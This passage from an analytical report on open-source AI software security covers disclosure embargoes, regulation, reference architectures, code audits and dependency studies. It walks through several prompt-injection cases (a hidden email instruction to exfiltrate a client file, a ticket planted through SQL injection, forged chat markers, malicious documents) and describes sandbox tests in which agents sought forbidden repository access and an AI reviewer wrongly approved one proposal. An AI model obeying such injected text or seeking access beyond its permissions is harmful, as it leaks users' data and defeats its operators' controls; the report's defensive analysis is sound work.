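If a repair takes 40 days in private and 10 in public, and the daily harm is the same either way, an embargo is better only when *q*, the chance that an attacker already has the flaw, is below 25%. But a public fix attracts more attackers. If that makes the daily harm five times as great, the embargo is better even when an attacker is certain to have the flaw.

The kernel's developers believe that *q* is high for AI-found bugs and try to keep *m* low by holding back the reproducer. Akrites' 30% duplicate rate, against Ozment's 7.7%, suggests that independent discovery has become more common. However, the rate covers only people who report what they find, so it doesn't measure how often attackers find the same bugs. People without AI tools can also find a flaw that someone else has found. Two finders reported BadHost in about the same month, one of them after manual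 analysis, and an attacker could have found it as either of them did. The flaw still stayed out of public view for roughly another three months.

Withholding the reproducer gives less protection as models get better at writing one from the fix. But every organisation that learns of an embargoed flaw may leak it. If 30 vendors each have a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 45%. Akrites would reduce the number of separate teams that know about the same embargoed flaw, but its database would be a very attractive target for attackers.

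The kernel's rule suits a project with many reviewers and a fast release process. It's FOSS expects a few more releases to show how well the rule works. A library with one maintainer would gain much less from posting a fix in public, because few people would review it and attackers would still see it. A short embargo with a firm end date seems better for such a project, especially if its largest users need a few days to prepare updates.

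The kernel's rule also relies on reporters to say that they used AI. A bug found by hand may be just as easy for a model to find, so how a bug was found is only a rough guide to how many others know about it.

### Gold Eagle and the Cyber Resilience Act

Governments have also begun to take part in disclosure. In July 2026, the US launched Gold Eagle to receive vulnerability reports and speed up repairs. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the programme should create a clearinghouse for open-source software and companies that run critical infrastructure, with CISA, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private partners taking part. The White House said the programme would use existing federal authorities and resources, which suggests that it places no new legal duty on maintainers. A month earlier, the Atlantic Council had warned of historic backlogs at the US institutions that track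 vulnerabilities. Without more staff, a clearinghouse would do little more than give finders another place to report flaws.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, creates reporting duties for manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A fuller notification must follow within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so they do not in themselves end an embargo.

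A company that sells a product containing vLLM would have had to meet these deadlines if it learned after that date that attackers were using BadHost against the product. The volunteer who maintains Starlette would not have had to meet them, because the act exempts people who develop open-source software outside commercial activity. Foundations that support software for commercial use are classed as "open-source software stewards". They have lighter duties, including having a documented security policy and cooperating with the authorities, and are exempt from fines under the act.

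From December 2027, manufacturers must also repair vulnerabilities without delay and have a policy for coordinated disclosure. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must report it to whoever maintains the component and share the code for any fix they have written. This should reduce free riding by sending some private fixes upstream. But if 40 manufacturers find the same flaw and comply with the law, an already overloaded maintainer could receive 40 reports of it.

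## Reference architectures and the copying of shared code

Developers can avoid some flaws by starting from a design that specialists have published. A good design can protect thousands of systems whose builders know little about security, but people who copy a design also copy any mistakes in it.

### From lists of risks to working code

Published guidance ranges from lists of risks, which are the most general, to code that anyone can run. OWASP's list for applications that contain language models ranks prompt injection first and supply-chain vulnerabilities third, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Building Secure AI by Design*. A developer can check a plan against the list but still has to work out the defences.

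NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for running a private model on someone else's machines. The model arrives encrypted and runs inside a small virtual machine that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. A separate service releases the decryption key only after the hardware proves that the virtual machine is secure. If the service released the key earlier, the owner of the machines could copy the weights.

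A protocol specification defines the messages that two programs exchange, as the Model Context Protocol does for agents and their tools. Developers still have to write the code, so a program can follow the protocol exactly and still contain a serious flaw. A reference implementation provides code that implements the protocol. For example, NVIDIA reports that Okta, an identity software company, is developing reference implementations of Cross App Access, an open protocol that connects agents to business applications.

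More concrete guidance saves developers more work, but they also copy its mistakes more exactly. A hundred teams that read the same list of risks will probably build different defences, but if they all paste in the same reference implementation, a faulty line can end up unchanged in all their products.

### Who writes the guidance

OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025) covers the whole process of building, releasing and monitoring a machine-learning model. It sets out the main risks, controls, open-source tools and people involved at each stage. Dell and Ericsson, both OpenSSF members, based it on a paper that Ericsson's researchers had written for telecom networks. They had found little practical advice on securing machine learning with the open-source tools that developers commonly use.

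OpenSSF invites outsiders to join its working group on AI and machine-learning security. The working group has set up a subgroup, Safe MCP, to develop a method for analysing the security of the Model Context Protocol. The Coalition for Secure AI's member companies write its guidance on agents and the protocol, while volunteers write OWASP's guidance on agents.

The rules for changing published code also vary. Anyone can propose a change to NOOA, NVIDIA's framework for agent harnesses, but NVIDIA maintains it. In July 2026, NOOA's repository had no governance file or roadmap, according to The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Forms 37-Member Open Secure AI Alliance and Open-Sources NOOA Framework* (2026). NVIDIA has given up more control over OpenShell, a program that restricts what agents can do. On 10 November, OpenShell joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation,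 at the Sandbox level, which is for experimental projects "not yet widely tested in production" (CNCF, 2026).

With so many groups writing guidance, a team may find several documents that cover the same ground in different terms. OpenSSF has joined MOSAIC, a group that aims to map its members' guidance and agree on definitions (OpenSSF, 2026). The Open Secure AI Alliance gathers many of the components that an agent needs, but it did not at first announce a single reference architecture (Campus Technology, *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). Developers who wanted to combine several components therefore had to work out how to connect them.

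### An email agent under attack

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to answer its clients' email. The agent can read the inbox, look up client records and send invoices. An attacker sends the firm an email with a hidden instruction to send the file `clients.csv` to an outside address before replying, and the model follows it. The firm has four open components that might help: SPIFFE and SPIRE for identity, Cedar for authorisation, OpenShell as a restricted runtime, and a log of the agent's actions.

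SPIFFE is a standard for naming programs and proving their identities. SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE checks facts about a running program, such as its machine and user account, and issues a short-lived certificate with the program's name. The firm's mail service can then reject any program without the mail agent's certificate. This stops an intruder from passing off another program as the agent, but it doesn't stop the attack in the email, because the request to send the file comes from the real mail agent.

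The firm still needs to identify each program to apply the right rules to it. It may also need to know whom an agent is acting for. IBM's Agent Identity, which works with OpenShell, records the person and the agent separately, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. The firm can then tell whether a bookkeeper or her agent sent a missing file.

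Cedar is a language from Amazon for writing rules about who may do what. The firm could write this one:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"mail-agent",
  action == Action::"sendFile",
  resource in Folder::"invoices"
)
when { context.recipient == resource.clientEmail };
```

The rule lets the mail agent send a file only if the file is in the invoices folder and the recipient's address is the one stored for that client. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. The client list is in another folder and the attacker's address does not match, so Cedar denies the request. The wording of the email does not affect the decision, because Cedar compares fixed facts and does not interpret text.

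However, Cedar only returns a decision, which the mail service has to request and enforce. An agent that can run its own code might bypass the mail service and upload the file straight to the attacker's website.

OpenShell blocks that route. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* explains that the agent runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment whose only connection to the network passes through a supervisor program. The supervisor blocks every connection unless the firm's policy permits it. The policy can take into account the program making the connection, its destination and the action requested, so the agent might be able to read client records but not change them. The agent can also use a service without seeing the password for it, so an attacker cannot trick the agent into revealing the password.

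NVIDIA puts these checks outside the agent so that the agent cannot switch them off, even if an attacker controls it. NOOA has some checks of its own for model-written code, but its documentation warns that they are "not a containment boundary", according to The Hacker News. Developers who let a NOOA agent run such code are supposed to do so inside a container, a virtual machine or OpenShell.

One version of the attack gets past every component because it uses only actions the agent is allowed to take. The attacker asks the agent to include the clients' names and account numbers in its reply, instead of asking for a file. The agent has a valid identity, and a second Cedar rule permits the reply because the firm has to let the agent answer people who write in. OpenShell lets the reply through as an ordinary request to the mail service.

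OpenShell logs every action it allows or denies. If the firm also logs the agent's prompts and tool calls, as Uber's ADR does, an investigator can trace the reply back to the hostile email. But this helps only after the data has left, and only if someone has a reason to investigate.

To prevent the theft, the firm would have to remove a permission. It could deny access to client records to the agent that reads strangers' email, or have an employee approve each reply, but either change would make the agent less useful. NVIDIA says existing approaches can reliably provide only two of safety, capability and autonomy at once, and presents OpenShell as a way to have all three. The email example suggests that OpenShell reduces this trade-off but does not remove it.

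### Evidence that the designs work

NVIDIA has tested OpenShell against agents that tried to gain permission to change a protected code repository. Biometric Update describes ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. When OpenShell blocks an agent, the agent can propose a change to the policy. In the test, an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that would have allowed changes. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent changed the repository.

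The result is encouraging because a second check caught the first one's mistake. But the 12 sessions lasted only nine hours in total, and the company that wrote the software also ran the test. Even if the sessions were equally demanding and independent, 12 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22% per session. The test also defined a breach clearly, as any change to the repository. The accounting firm's problem is harder because the stolen data leaves in a permitted reply.

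Figures on adoption are vague. *Nvidia передала независимому фонду систему защиты автономных ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian news report, says that more than 100 organisations use OpenShell and that the community has contributed over 10,000 code changes. Biometric Update, citing NVIDIA, gives a similar number of organisations, but describes them as "working with" a wider platform that includes OpenShell. One of them, Scale AI, was still working towards an integration, so the number may include partners that do not yet rely on OpenShell for containment.

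The wider platform also includes Sentry, a reference design for monitoring agents from separate hardware that they cannot reach. This could help if an attacker escaped the sandbox and took over the host computer. Sentry runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 processors, so anyone who adopts the whole design has to buy them. OpenShell runs on ordinary processors.

No published study appears to compare break-ins, or even flaws, before and after organisations adopted one of these designs. The case for them rests on demonstrations and the judgement of experts, who largely agree. GitLab (2026) describes the same pattern in its own product, where each agent has an explicit identity, restricted tools and actions that the company can audit, but gives no figures on its effect. A company that introduced such controls one department at a time could provide better evidence by running the same attacks against departments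 with and without them.

### A mistake copied between serving engines

*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) provides more direct evidence that shared code can spread flaws. It traces one mistake through several programs that run language models. Lumelsky works for Oligo, a security company that sells a product for detecting attacks that exploit such flaws.

A serving engine often spreads its work over several processes or machines that send messages to one another. Many engines used a messaging library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version has a convenient function that unpacks each incoming message with pickle, which can run code hidden in the data. Some engines accepted messages from the network without checking who had sent them, so an attacker who could reach the right port could take over the machine.

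Oligo noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then found nearly identical code elsewhere.

| Software | Repaired | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Required proof that a message came from a trusted sender |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with a safer format |
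| SGLang | Not fully by November 2025 | Made incomplete repairs |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Not by November 2025 | None |

SGLang's vulnerable file was copied from vLLM and began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Modular borrowed code from both projects. Lumelsky shows that Meta and NVIDIA made the same mistake, but he does not show that they copied a file. Their developers may have independently chosen the same convenient function, whose documentation, he suggests, gave little warning of the danger. A clear warning from the messaging library's maintainers might have prevented several of these flaws.

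In the seven months between Meta's repair and vLLM's, anyone who read about Meta's flaw could have searched other engines for the same function. vLLM's users would not have learned of their risk from Meta's CVE, which covered only Meta's software. Even after the repair, vLLM's older engine remained vulnerable for anyone who still used it, according to DigiconAsia.

Lumelsky also reports thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of them clearly on working AI servers. Some operators had therefore exposed a channel that developers may have assumed was private. The total is not a count of vulnerable engines, because other software uses ZeroMQ too.

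### Database connectors that people kept using

Anthropic published reference implementations of connectors for its Model Context Protocol, including one for SQLite, a small database program. It clearly labelled the code as a demonstration not meant for production. According to Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, people forked or copied the code more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it in May 2025.

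The connector pasted users' text directly into database commands, so an attacker could write text that ended the intended command and started another. This attack is known as SQL injection. The standard defence is to pass commands and data to the database separately, which has been OWASP's first recommendation for more than a decade.

Trend Micro showed how the flaw could let an attacker control an agent. In its demonstration, customers submit support tickets through a web form, and an agent handles those marked "open". The attacker submits a ticket whose text creates a second ticket, already marked "open", that contains instructions for the agent. A safety check that examines only "pending" tickets misses it. The agent treats the ticket as trusted because it comes from the company's own database, and emails a file of customer data to the attacker. A rule on recipients like the accounting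 firm's would have stopped that email, but not every other misuse of the database.

Trend Micro reported the flaw privately in June. Anthropic replied that the flaw was out of scope because the repository was an archived demonstration, and no patch was planned. That is a defensible policy for a demonstration, but it left everyone who had copied the code to find and fix the flaw themselves. Trend Micro thinks many copies are probably in production. The number of forks does not prove this, because people often fork a project only to study it or try a change.

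Downloads of a similar connector are better evidence of continued use. Anthropic's reference connector for PostgreSQL, a larger database program, had a flaw that let attackers bypass its read-only restriction. Anthropic retired it in July 2025, but in August people and automated systems were still downloading the main package 21,000 times a week, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Mcp Vulnerability Case Study* (2025). Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, had fixed the flaw in its own fork. A fix for the original existed, but nobody had released it, so anyone who installed the package under its original name still got the vulnerable version.

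Even code written to demonstrate safe practice can contain serious flaws. In January 2026, the security company Cyata reported several such flaws in Anthropic's reference connector for Git, which developers use to track changes to code. The connector was supposed to show how to give agents safe access to code repositories, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026). Attackers could reach files and in some cases run their own code using only prompt injection. The flaws affected default installations of versions released before 18 December 2025.

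Other developers make similar mistakes without using Anthropic's code. Akamai examined about 300 official connectors and found vulnerabilities in the connectors for three widely used projects. In each case, the checks between the connector and the database or service behind it were missing or faulty. Some repeated flaws therefore come from the way developers commonly build connectors rather than from a shared source file.

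### How often related projects share a flaw

*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how flaws recur across the software used to train, run and connect AI models. The researchers collected 688 GitHub repositories and 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities came from only 18 projects, and 232 had enough published detail to show how an attacker would trigger them.

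Projects that did similar jobs had similar flaws. Nine flaws in five projects involved unsafe loading of model files, and another 11 in seven projects let an attacker make a server send a request to an address the attacker chose. The researchers call a flaw a variant if it works the same way as a known one. Variants can arise when developers copy code or independently make the same mistake.

LLaMA-Factory, a tool for further training language models, let users enter the location of an adapter, a small set of extra weights. It loaded the file without a safety check, so a malicious file could run code. Researchers found a variant of this flaw in ms-swift, a similar tool, where the location passed through a separate command before reaching the same unsafe loading function. A scanner that looked for identical code, or for a direct link between entering the location and loading the file, could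 have missed it.

The researchers then built InfraScope, a system of AI agents that searches for variants of a known flaw. One agent describes how the known flaw works and maps the parts of another project. A second searches the parts most likely to contain a variant. A third tries to confirm each finding, where possible by running an attack in an isolated environment. They tested the system with eight known flaws and 20 popular repositories. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and with Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter the results of a conventional code scanner.

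| Tool | Real flaws found | False findings | Known real flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 45 |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 44 |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 59 |

InfraScope found almost as many real flaws as Claude Code did and reported far fewer false ones, which waste maintainers' time. But it missed 45 of the 69 flaws in the comparison. The true number may be higher, because the 69 include only flaws that at least one tool reported. Many of the misses came from a limit on how long InfraScope searched each repository. When the researchers let it search one project for longer, it found the flaws it had missed there, at about three times the cost. InfraScope also ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, and would probably miss fewer flaws with a newer model.

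The researchers report more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including those from a separate test on the agent program OpenClaw. Maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them, and four had received CVEs. These confirmations matter because the researchers themselves had judged which findings in the comparison were real.

The study shows that one disclosed flaw can lead to others in related projects. Dong and colleagues deliberately chose popular projects with similar counterparts, so the study does not show how common this is. It also does not distinguish copied flaws from independent mistakes, so its numbers do not measure the harm done by sharing code.

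Attackers can also use a published flaw to search for variants. Whoever coordinates a disclosure could run such a search during the embargo and privately warn the maintainers of related projects. In the ZeroMQ case, vLLM's maintainers might have been warned months sooner if someone had searched early. But more people would then know about the first flaw before its fix was public.

### One good design or one repeated mistake

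Sharing reviewed code can reduce the average number of firms exposed to a serious flaw, but it also means that one flaw can expose them all. Suppose 200 firms need a database connector. If each writes its own, and 10% of the connectors have a serious flaw, 20 firms are exposed. If all 200 use one connector that specialists have reviewed, the chance of a serious flaw might be only 2%, so on average four firms would be exposed. That average combines a 98% chance that no firm is exposed with a 2% chance that all 200 are, in which case an attacker could use one method against every firm.

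If a flaw appears, the damage depends on how the firms obtained the code. Suppose they installed the connector as a maintained package. The maintainers can publish one repair, and if 90% of firms install it within a month, 20 remain exposed. If the firms pasted the code into their own products, perhaps only 10% will learn of the flaw and repair it in that time, leaving 180 exposed. In Varian's terms, one correct repair is enough only while the users still depend on the original, because each firm that has copied the code must repair its own copy.

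With these numbers, sharing reduces the average number of exposed firms even if everyone pastes the code. If the shared connector is no better than what the firms would have written themselves, the average is 20 either way, but with sharing, an attacker can use a single flaw against every firm. Anthropic's SQLite connector came close to this worst case. It lacked a standard defence, many people copied it, and nobody maintained the original.

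Reference implementations are especially likely to cause this problem, because their developers may see them as demonstrations while users treat them as finished products. A warning label does not seem to be enough. Publishers would do better to review such code as if it were going into production and to keep fixing it while many people still download it. If they cannot, they could withdraw the package or direct users to a maintained fork, such as Zed's.

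Developers who copy code can also make later repairs easier by recording its source. The comment in SGLang's file helped Oligo trace the flaw to vLLM. Lumelsky notes that AI assistants tend to repeat common examples, including vulnerable ones, but their code usually has no such comment. In a survey of more than 19,000 connector repositories, Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* found signs of AI-generated code in 42.6% of those it manually classified as vulnerable, compared with at least 20% overall. The comparison does not prove that AI assistants caused the flaws, since inexperienced developers may both rely on them more and make more mistakes. But if developers increasingly get their code from assistants, maintainers will find it harder to work out who needs a repair.

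## Audits of open-source AI projects

Projects are more likely to catch a careless or copied mistake if they scan their code, review every change and tell outsiders where to report flaws. In late 2024, OSTIF and Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, had the security company Ada Logics check how many popular AI projects took these steps.

### The 25-project audit

*A security health check of 25 popular open source AI/LLM projects* describes an audit that Korczynski and Korczynski carried out for Ada Logics. They chose projects that were popular, active on GitHub and relevant to AI development. Each had between 1,900 and 172,000 GitHub stars. The list included LangChain, llama.cpp and safetensors, but not vLLM or PyTorch. Eight of the 25 came from Hugging Face, so one company's habits had a large effect on the totals.

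The auditors did not contact maintainers beforehand, so the projects could not prepare. The auditors reported flaws privately and did not disclose which project had which result. Withholding the names protects users of software that still needs a fix, but it also prevents outsiders from checking a result or following one project's progress.

| Finding in late 2024 and early 2025 | Projects, of 25 |
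|---|---|
| Ran no static security analysis | 19 |
| Had dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 |
| Had no automatic updater for dependencies | 14 |
| Had no security policy | 16 |
| Were wholly or partly inactive | 4 |
| Ran fuzz tests continuously | 0 |
| Consistently required two independent approvals | 0 |

Static analysis tools search source code for patterns that often indicate a flaw, without running the program. Only one project ran such a tool on every change.

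A dependency is a package that a project relies on. Five projects had 100 or more dependencies with known vulnerabilities, and another five had nine or fewer. In a few projects, most of the vulnerable packages belonged to example code, which users seldom put into production. A project may also never call the faulty part of a package. So although the 20 projects were exposed to known flaws, an attacker could not necessarily exploit those flaws.

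The strict approval standard required each change to have approval from two maintainers who had written none of it, so a project with fewer than three active maintainers could not meet the standard for its own maintainers' work. More worryingly, many projects accepted some changes without any review.

### Projects with no CVEs

Thirteen of the projects had at least one CVE from the previous two years. The auditors looked for signs of earlier security work in the other 12 and found none, so these projects may lack recent CVEs only because nobody had checked them for vulnerabilities.

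Suppose one library contains 40 flaws that nobody searches for, and another contains ten, of which researchers find five. The first library will have no CVEs and the second will have five. A company that chose the library with fewer CVEs would pick the one with four times as many flaws.

The auditors may have missed some earlier work. Trail of Bits had published an audit of safetensors, one of the 25 projects, in 2023. Unless safetensors was among the 13 projects with a CVE, at least one of the other 12 had received a professional review, though a single exception would not change the general pattern.

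Results from a GitHub funding programme fit the same explanation. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that 138 projects received money and security training, and lists 191 new CVEs among the programme's results. Maintainers probably found and published flaws that were already there. However, many of the projects have little to do with AI, and GitHub does not report how many CVEs similar unfunded projects published.

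### Ten flaws in 100 hours

Korczynski and Korczynski also spent four hours reading each project's code, or 100 hours in total. They focused on OWASP's list of risks for applications that contain language models and found ten AI-specific vulnerabilities. Only one of the projects' earlier CVEs was of a type on that list. Earlier researchers may not have been looking for such flaws, or maintainers may not have regarded them as vulnerabilities.

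Several of the ten were prompt injections that worked in much the same way as SQL injection. One application combined users' messages and its own instructions in a single text, with markers to show where each part began and ended, but did not remove these markers from what users wrote. An attacker could end his own message early, open a false system message and write instructions that the model would treat as the developer's. The developers could stop this version of the attack by removing or disabling any markers in users' text.

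Two other applications downloaded training data or model input without checking that it was what they expected. Anyone who took over the server could have replaced the data. None of the 25 projects verified a signature, hash or record of origin for external data. OpenSSF was still developing its tool for signing models, but developers of ordinary software had been checking hashes for years.

A third kind of flaw is harder to classify. One application let people upload documents and ask a model about them. The auditors showed that a malicious document could make the model ignore the other documents or recommend something harmful to the user's health. They could not trace the problem to a faulty line of code, and they acknowledged that no available mechanism prevents such attacks. The maintainers might reasonably reply that every application of this type has the same weakness. If auditors count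 this weakness as a vulnerability, almost any program that gives a model untrusted documents has at least one.

The ten findings show that even a quick review by specialists could find flaws that the projects' developers and users had not dealt with, but four hours is far too short to show that a project is safe.

### What fuzzing found

A fuzzer sends a program large numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. To test a program that loads models, for example, it might take a valid file and change the header so that it describes a tensor far larger than the file. A loader that doesn't check the size may then read or overwrite memory used for other data. Programs in C and C++ are prone to such errors, and an attacker can sometimes exploit them to run code.

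Ada Logics wrote fuzz tests for one project in a language of this kind and connected them to OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for running such tests continuously. The tests found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. This is stronger evidence than most of the audit's counts, because a developer can reproduce each crash. But it comes from a single project, and fuzzing would probably find fewer serious flaws in projects written entirely in Python, which manages memory for the programmer.

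Whether a project has fuzz tests is also a poor measure of how well it uses them. By April 2026, OSS-Fuzz was testing llama.cpp, so an auditor with a checklist could have recorded the project as "fuzzed". But one of the tests, for the code that reads grammars, exercised only 14.39% of the functions it could reach, according to *Fuzz introspector* (2026).

The security company Cyera later examined three places where llama.cpp handles untrusted data, including the headers of model files and requests to its server. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* lists ten vulnerabilities from that work. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that they included use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Fuzzers often catch these errors, but only if a test reaches the right code in the right order.

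### How long flaws remain in dependencies

Ada Logics counted vulnerable dependencies at one moment. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how long such flaws had existed. The researchers collected the public code of 52 open-source language models, which used 482 Python packages. A database from the security company Snyk listed 890 vulnerabilities in those packages. For each vulnerability, the researchers recorded the dates of the first affected version, the public disclosure and the fix. They also read changes to the models' code to see how quickly developers switched to fixed versions.

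| Interval | What the median covers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First affected version to disclosure | 890 package vulnerabilities | 56.2 months |
| Disclosure to repaired version | Only the 28% repaired after disclosure | 25 days |
| Repaired version to update of a model's code | 79 updates, in at most nine of the 52 repositories | 11 days |

Of the flaws, 68.9% already had a repair when they became public. For those flaws, the first interval includes the time needed for the repair, and the wait after disclosure was zero. The 25 days describe only a minority of flaws, and another 3.1% never received a repair. The three medians therefore cannot be added to give a typical flaw lifetime of 56.2 months and 36 days.

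The 11-day median covers an even narrower group, because only nine repositories had accepted any change that dealt with a vulnerability. It leaves out developers who never updated a package, whose users stayed exposed longest, so it shows only how quickly the more attentive developers acted. Even so, their slowest update came 502 days after the repaired version was released.

The median of 56.2 months for the first interval also needs careful interpretation. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible accounted for 632 of the 890 flaws. TensorFlow is a machine-learning library, but Django is for building websites and Ansible is for managing servers. Liu and colleagues compare the 56.2 months with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages and suggest that AI packages may get less scrutiny. That explanation does not fit TensorFlow well, since 200 of its flaws became public in 2021 alone. A thorough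 search finds old flaws, so good security work can raise the median.

A single TensorFlow release, which fixed 117 low-severity flaws at once, also affects the second interval. The paper's percentages imply that about 249 flaws were fixed after disclosure, at least 76 of them in this release. The 25-day median may therefore be a poor measure of how quickly other packages' maintainers respond.

Liu and colleagues also report that 25 of 33 repositories that listed their required packages allowed at least one vulnerable version. They counted a range such as "version 2 or later" as vulnerable if any version within it had a flaw. Someone who installs the model's code today will normally get the newest version in the range, so the count includes repositories whose new users are not exposed.

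Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu (2025), in *Security in the Wild*, used 50 GitHub advisories for popular AI software to measure a different interval, from the release of an affected version to the release of a repaired one. The median was 41 days for applications built around language models and 398.5 days for software that runs models locally, mainly vLLM and llama.cpp. For 19 of the flaws, the advisory did not state which version introduced the problem, so the researchers assumed it had been there since the project's first release. This assumption lengthens the measured intervals, and it affected almost half the flaws in the local serving software but fewer than a third of those in the applications. It may therefore explain some of the difference between the medians.

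### How reporting instructions fail

The 16 projects without a security policy gave researchers no instructions for reporting a flaw privately. *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (Kanaji, Reid and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens in such cases, using public GitHub issues (questions, requests and bug reports) that mentioned a SECURITY.md file. The issues came from open-source projects in general, not only AI projects. Kanaji, Reid and colleagues read a random sample of 711 issues and discarded 190 that were not about the file.

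The remaining 521 included 414 that asked maintainers to add a file or pointed out that it was missing. Researchers had submitted 250 of these through the reward site huntr, so many of these researchers probably had a flaw to report. They had to ask in public where to send it, which may have alerted attackers to an unrepaired flaw in the project.

Half of the issues about security policies stayed open for more than seven days. The real delay is probably longer, because Kanaji and colleagues included only closed issues. Issues that linked to an explanation of security policies stayed open for a median of seven days, compared with nine for those without a link, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

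Another 61 issues asked for changes to existing policies, including corrections to email addresses. Email is the most common channel for these reports, according to *Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain* (2025), so a wrong address can make the file useless. In five issues, people had seen a policy but still asked how to report a flaw. Some users pointed out that GitHub also has a button for private reports and said it was unclear which route the project preferred. A maintainer can prevent these problems by naming one channel and occasionally sending a test message through it.

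### Audits and repeat measurements in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 25-project audit. Researchers have instead examined single projects in more depth or measured different groups.

In January and February 2026, Trail of Bits audited ExecuTorch, which runs PyTorch models on phones and other small devices. OSTIF reports 42 security findings, eight of them high severity. Most involved missing checks on data in model files, and the auditors recommended reviewing the whole component. The audit took over a month, while the safetensors audit took a week, so the two totals cannot be used to judge which project is safer.

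The ExecuTorch auditors also later reviewed the fixes. They delivered a draft report on 17 February and a final report that included this review on 25 June, according to Trail of Bits' *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (2026). Publishing such a review lets users see what the audit changed, which the totals from the 25 projects do not show.

Alpha-Omega reports that X41's audit of vLLM, which uncovered the critical flaw BadHost, is also complete. According to CERT.UG, BadHost had been present since version 0.3.0. X41, an outside specialist, found the flaw even though vLLM had already been heavily examined. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues had counted 18 published advisories for vLLM by June 2025, more than for any other project they studied.

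In *Agentic AI Momentum Report*, Boysel (2026) tracked 116 open-source projects for building and running agents. Unpatched CVEs in these projects grew about 2.6-fold between December 2025 and June 2026, to roughly 9,200. Boysel links the rise to the spread of automated scanning, so better detection may account for much of it. The total may also include the same flaw many times, since a vulnerability in a shared package affects every project that depends on it.

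Each project in GitHub's funding programme receives part of its $10,000 only at security check-ins after six and 12 months, according to the company's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. If GitHub published each project's results from the start and from both check-ins, outsiders could see which improvements lasted.

### Popularity, baselines and harm

Ada Logics chose popular projects, and less popular ones are probably in worse condition. The auditors judged 21 of the 25 to be active. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) describes an analysis in which 75.9% of packages from PyPI, the main public index of Python software, scored zero for active maintenance. Liu and colleagues found that packages whose flaws had been fixed had a median of 63,144 stars, compared with 13,079 for those whose flaws had not. The audit covers projects that matter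 to many people, but it cannot represent open-source AI as a whole. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, finding 19 without static analysis would be compatible with a true share of about 55% to 91%.

The audit also had no comparison group. Nine of the 25 projects (36%) had a security policy, while an earlier study cited by Kanaji and colleagues found one in only 7% of projects on GitHub. The two samples differ in date and selection, but on this evidence AI projects may have been better prepared than most. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) included a baseline. It used OpenSSF's Scorecard, which rates a project's security practices from 0 to 10, on 5,937 repositories of research software and found a median score of 2.9. Projects of the Apache Software Foundation, an established open-source organisation, had a median of only 3.9, so the research software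 was less far behind than its low score might suggest. A comparison with closed software would be even more useful for judging community work, but outsiders usually cannot inspect a company's private code or review records.

The results also describe the projects as they were in late 2024 and early 2025. Between January 2025 and January 2026, GitHub's database gained 295 advisories that mentioned language-model components, according to *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026). Aniszczyk and colleagues also noticed in 2026 that AI-generated reports had improved, so four hours with a current model would probably uncover more than four hours of reading did during the audits. Some of the 25 projects may since have adopted the missing practices. Because the auditors did not publish results by project, a later team could compare only the totals unless Ada Logics shared its records.

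Most of the audit's counts describe practices, so they don't show whether projects with better practices have fewer vulnerabilities. In Boysel's data, projects for operating agents safely had the highest average score for security practices, 91%, but still had a considerable backlog of unpatched CVEs. To measure harm, auditors would also need to know who was running the vulnerable versions and whether attackers had broken in, neither of which they can learn from a project's source code.

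## Whether maintenance and funding reduce vulnerabilities

Suppose project A has 20 flaws, of which its developers have found ten, and project B has 40, of which its developers have found four. B can look safer because fewer of its flaws are known. The same problem makes it hard to tell whether a grant has worked. Suppose B's developers fix their four flaws, and a foundation then pays for a year of security work on B. The new staff find 16 more flaws and fix 14 of them without adding any. B now has 22 flaws instead of 36, but the number of known, unfixed flaws has risen from zero to two.

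| Measure for project B | Before the grant | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to date | 4 | 20 |
| Reported flaws awaiting a fix | 0 | 2 |
| Flaws left in the code, known or unknown | 36 | 22 |

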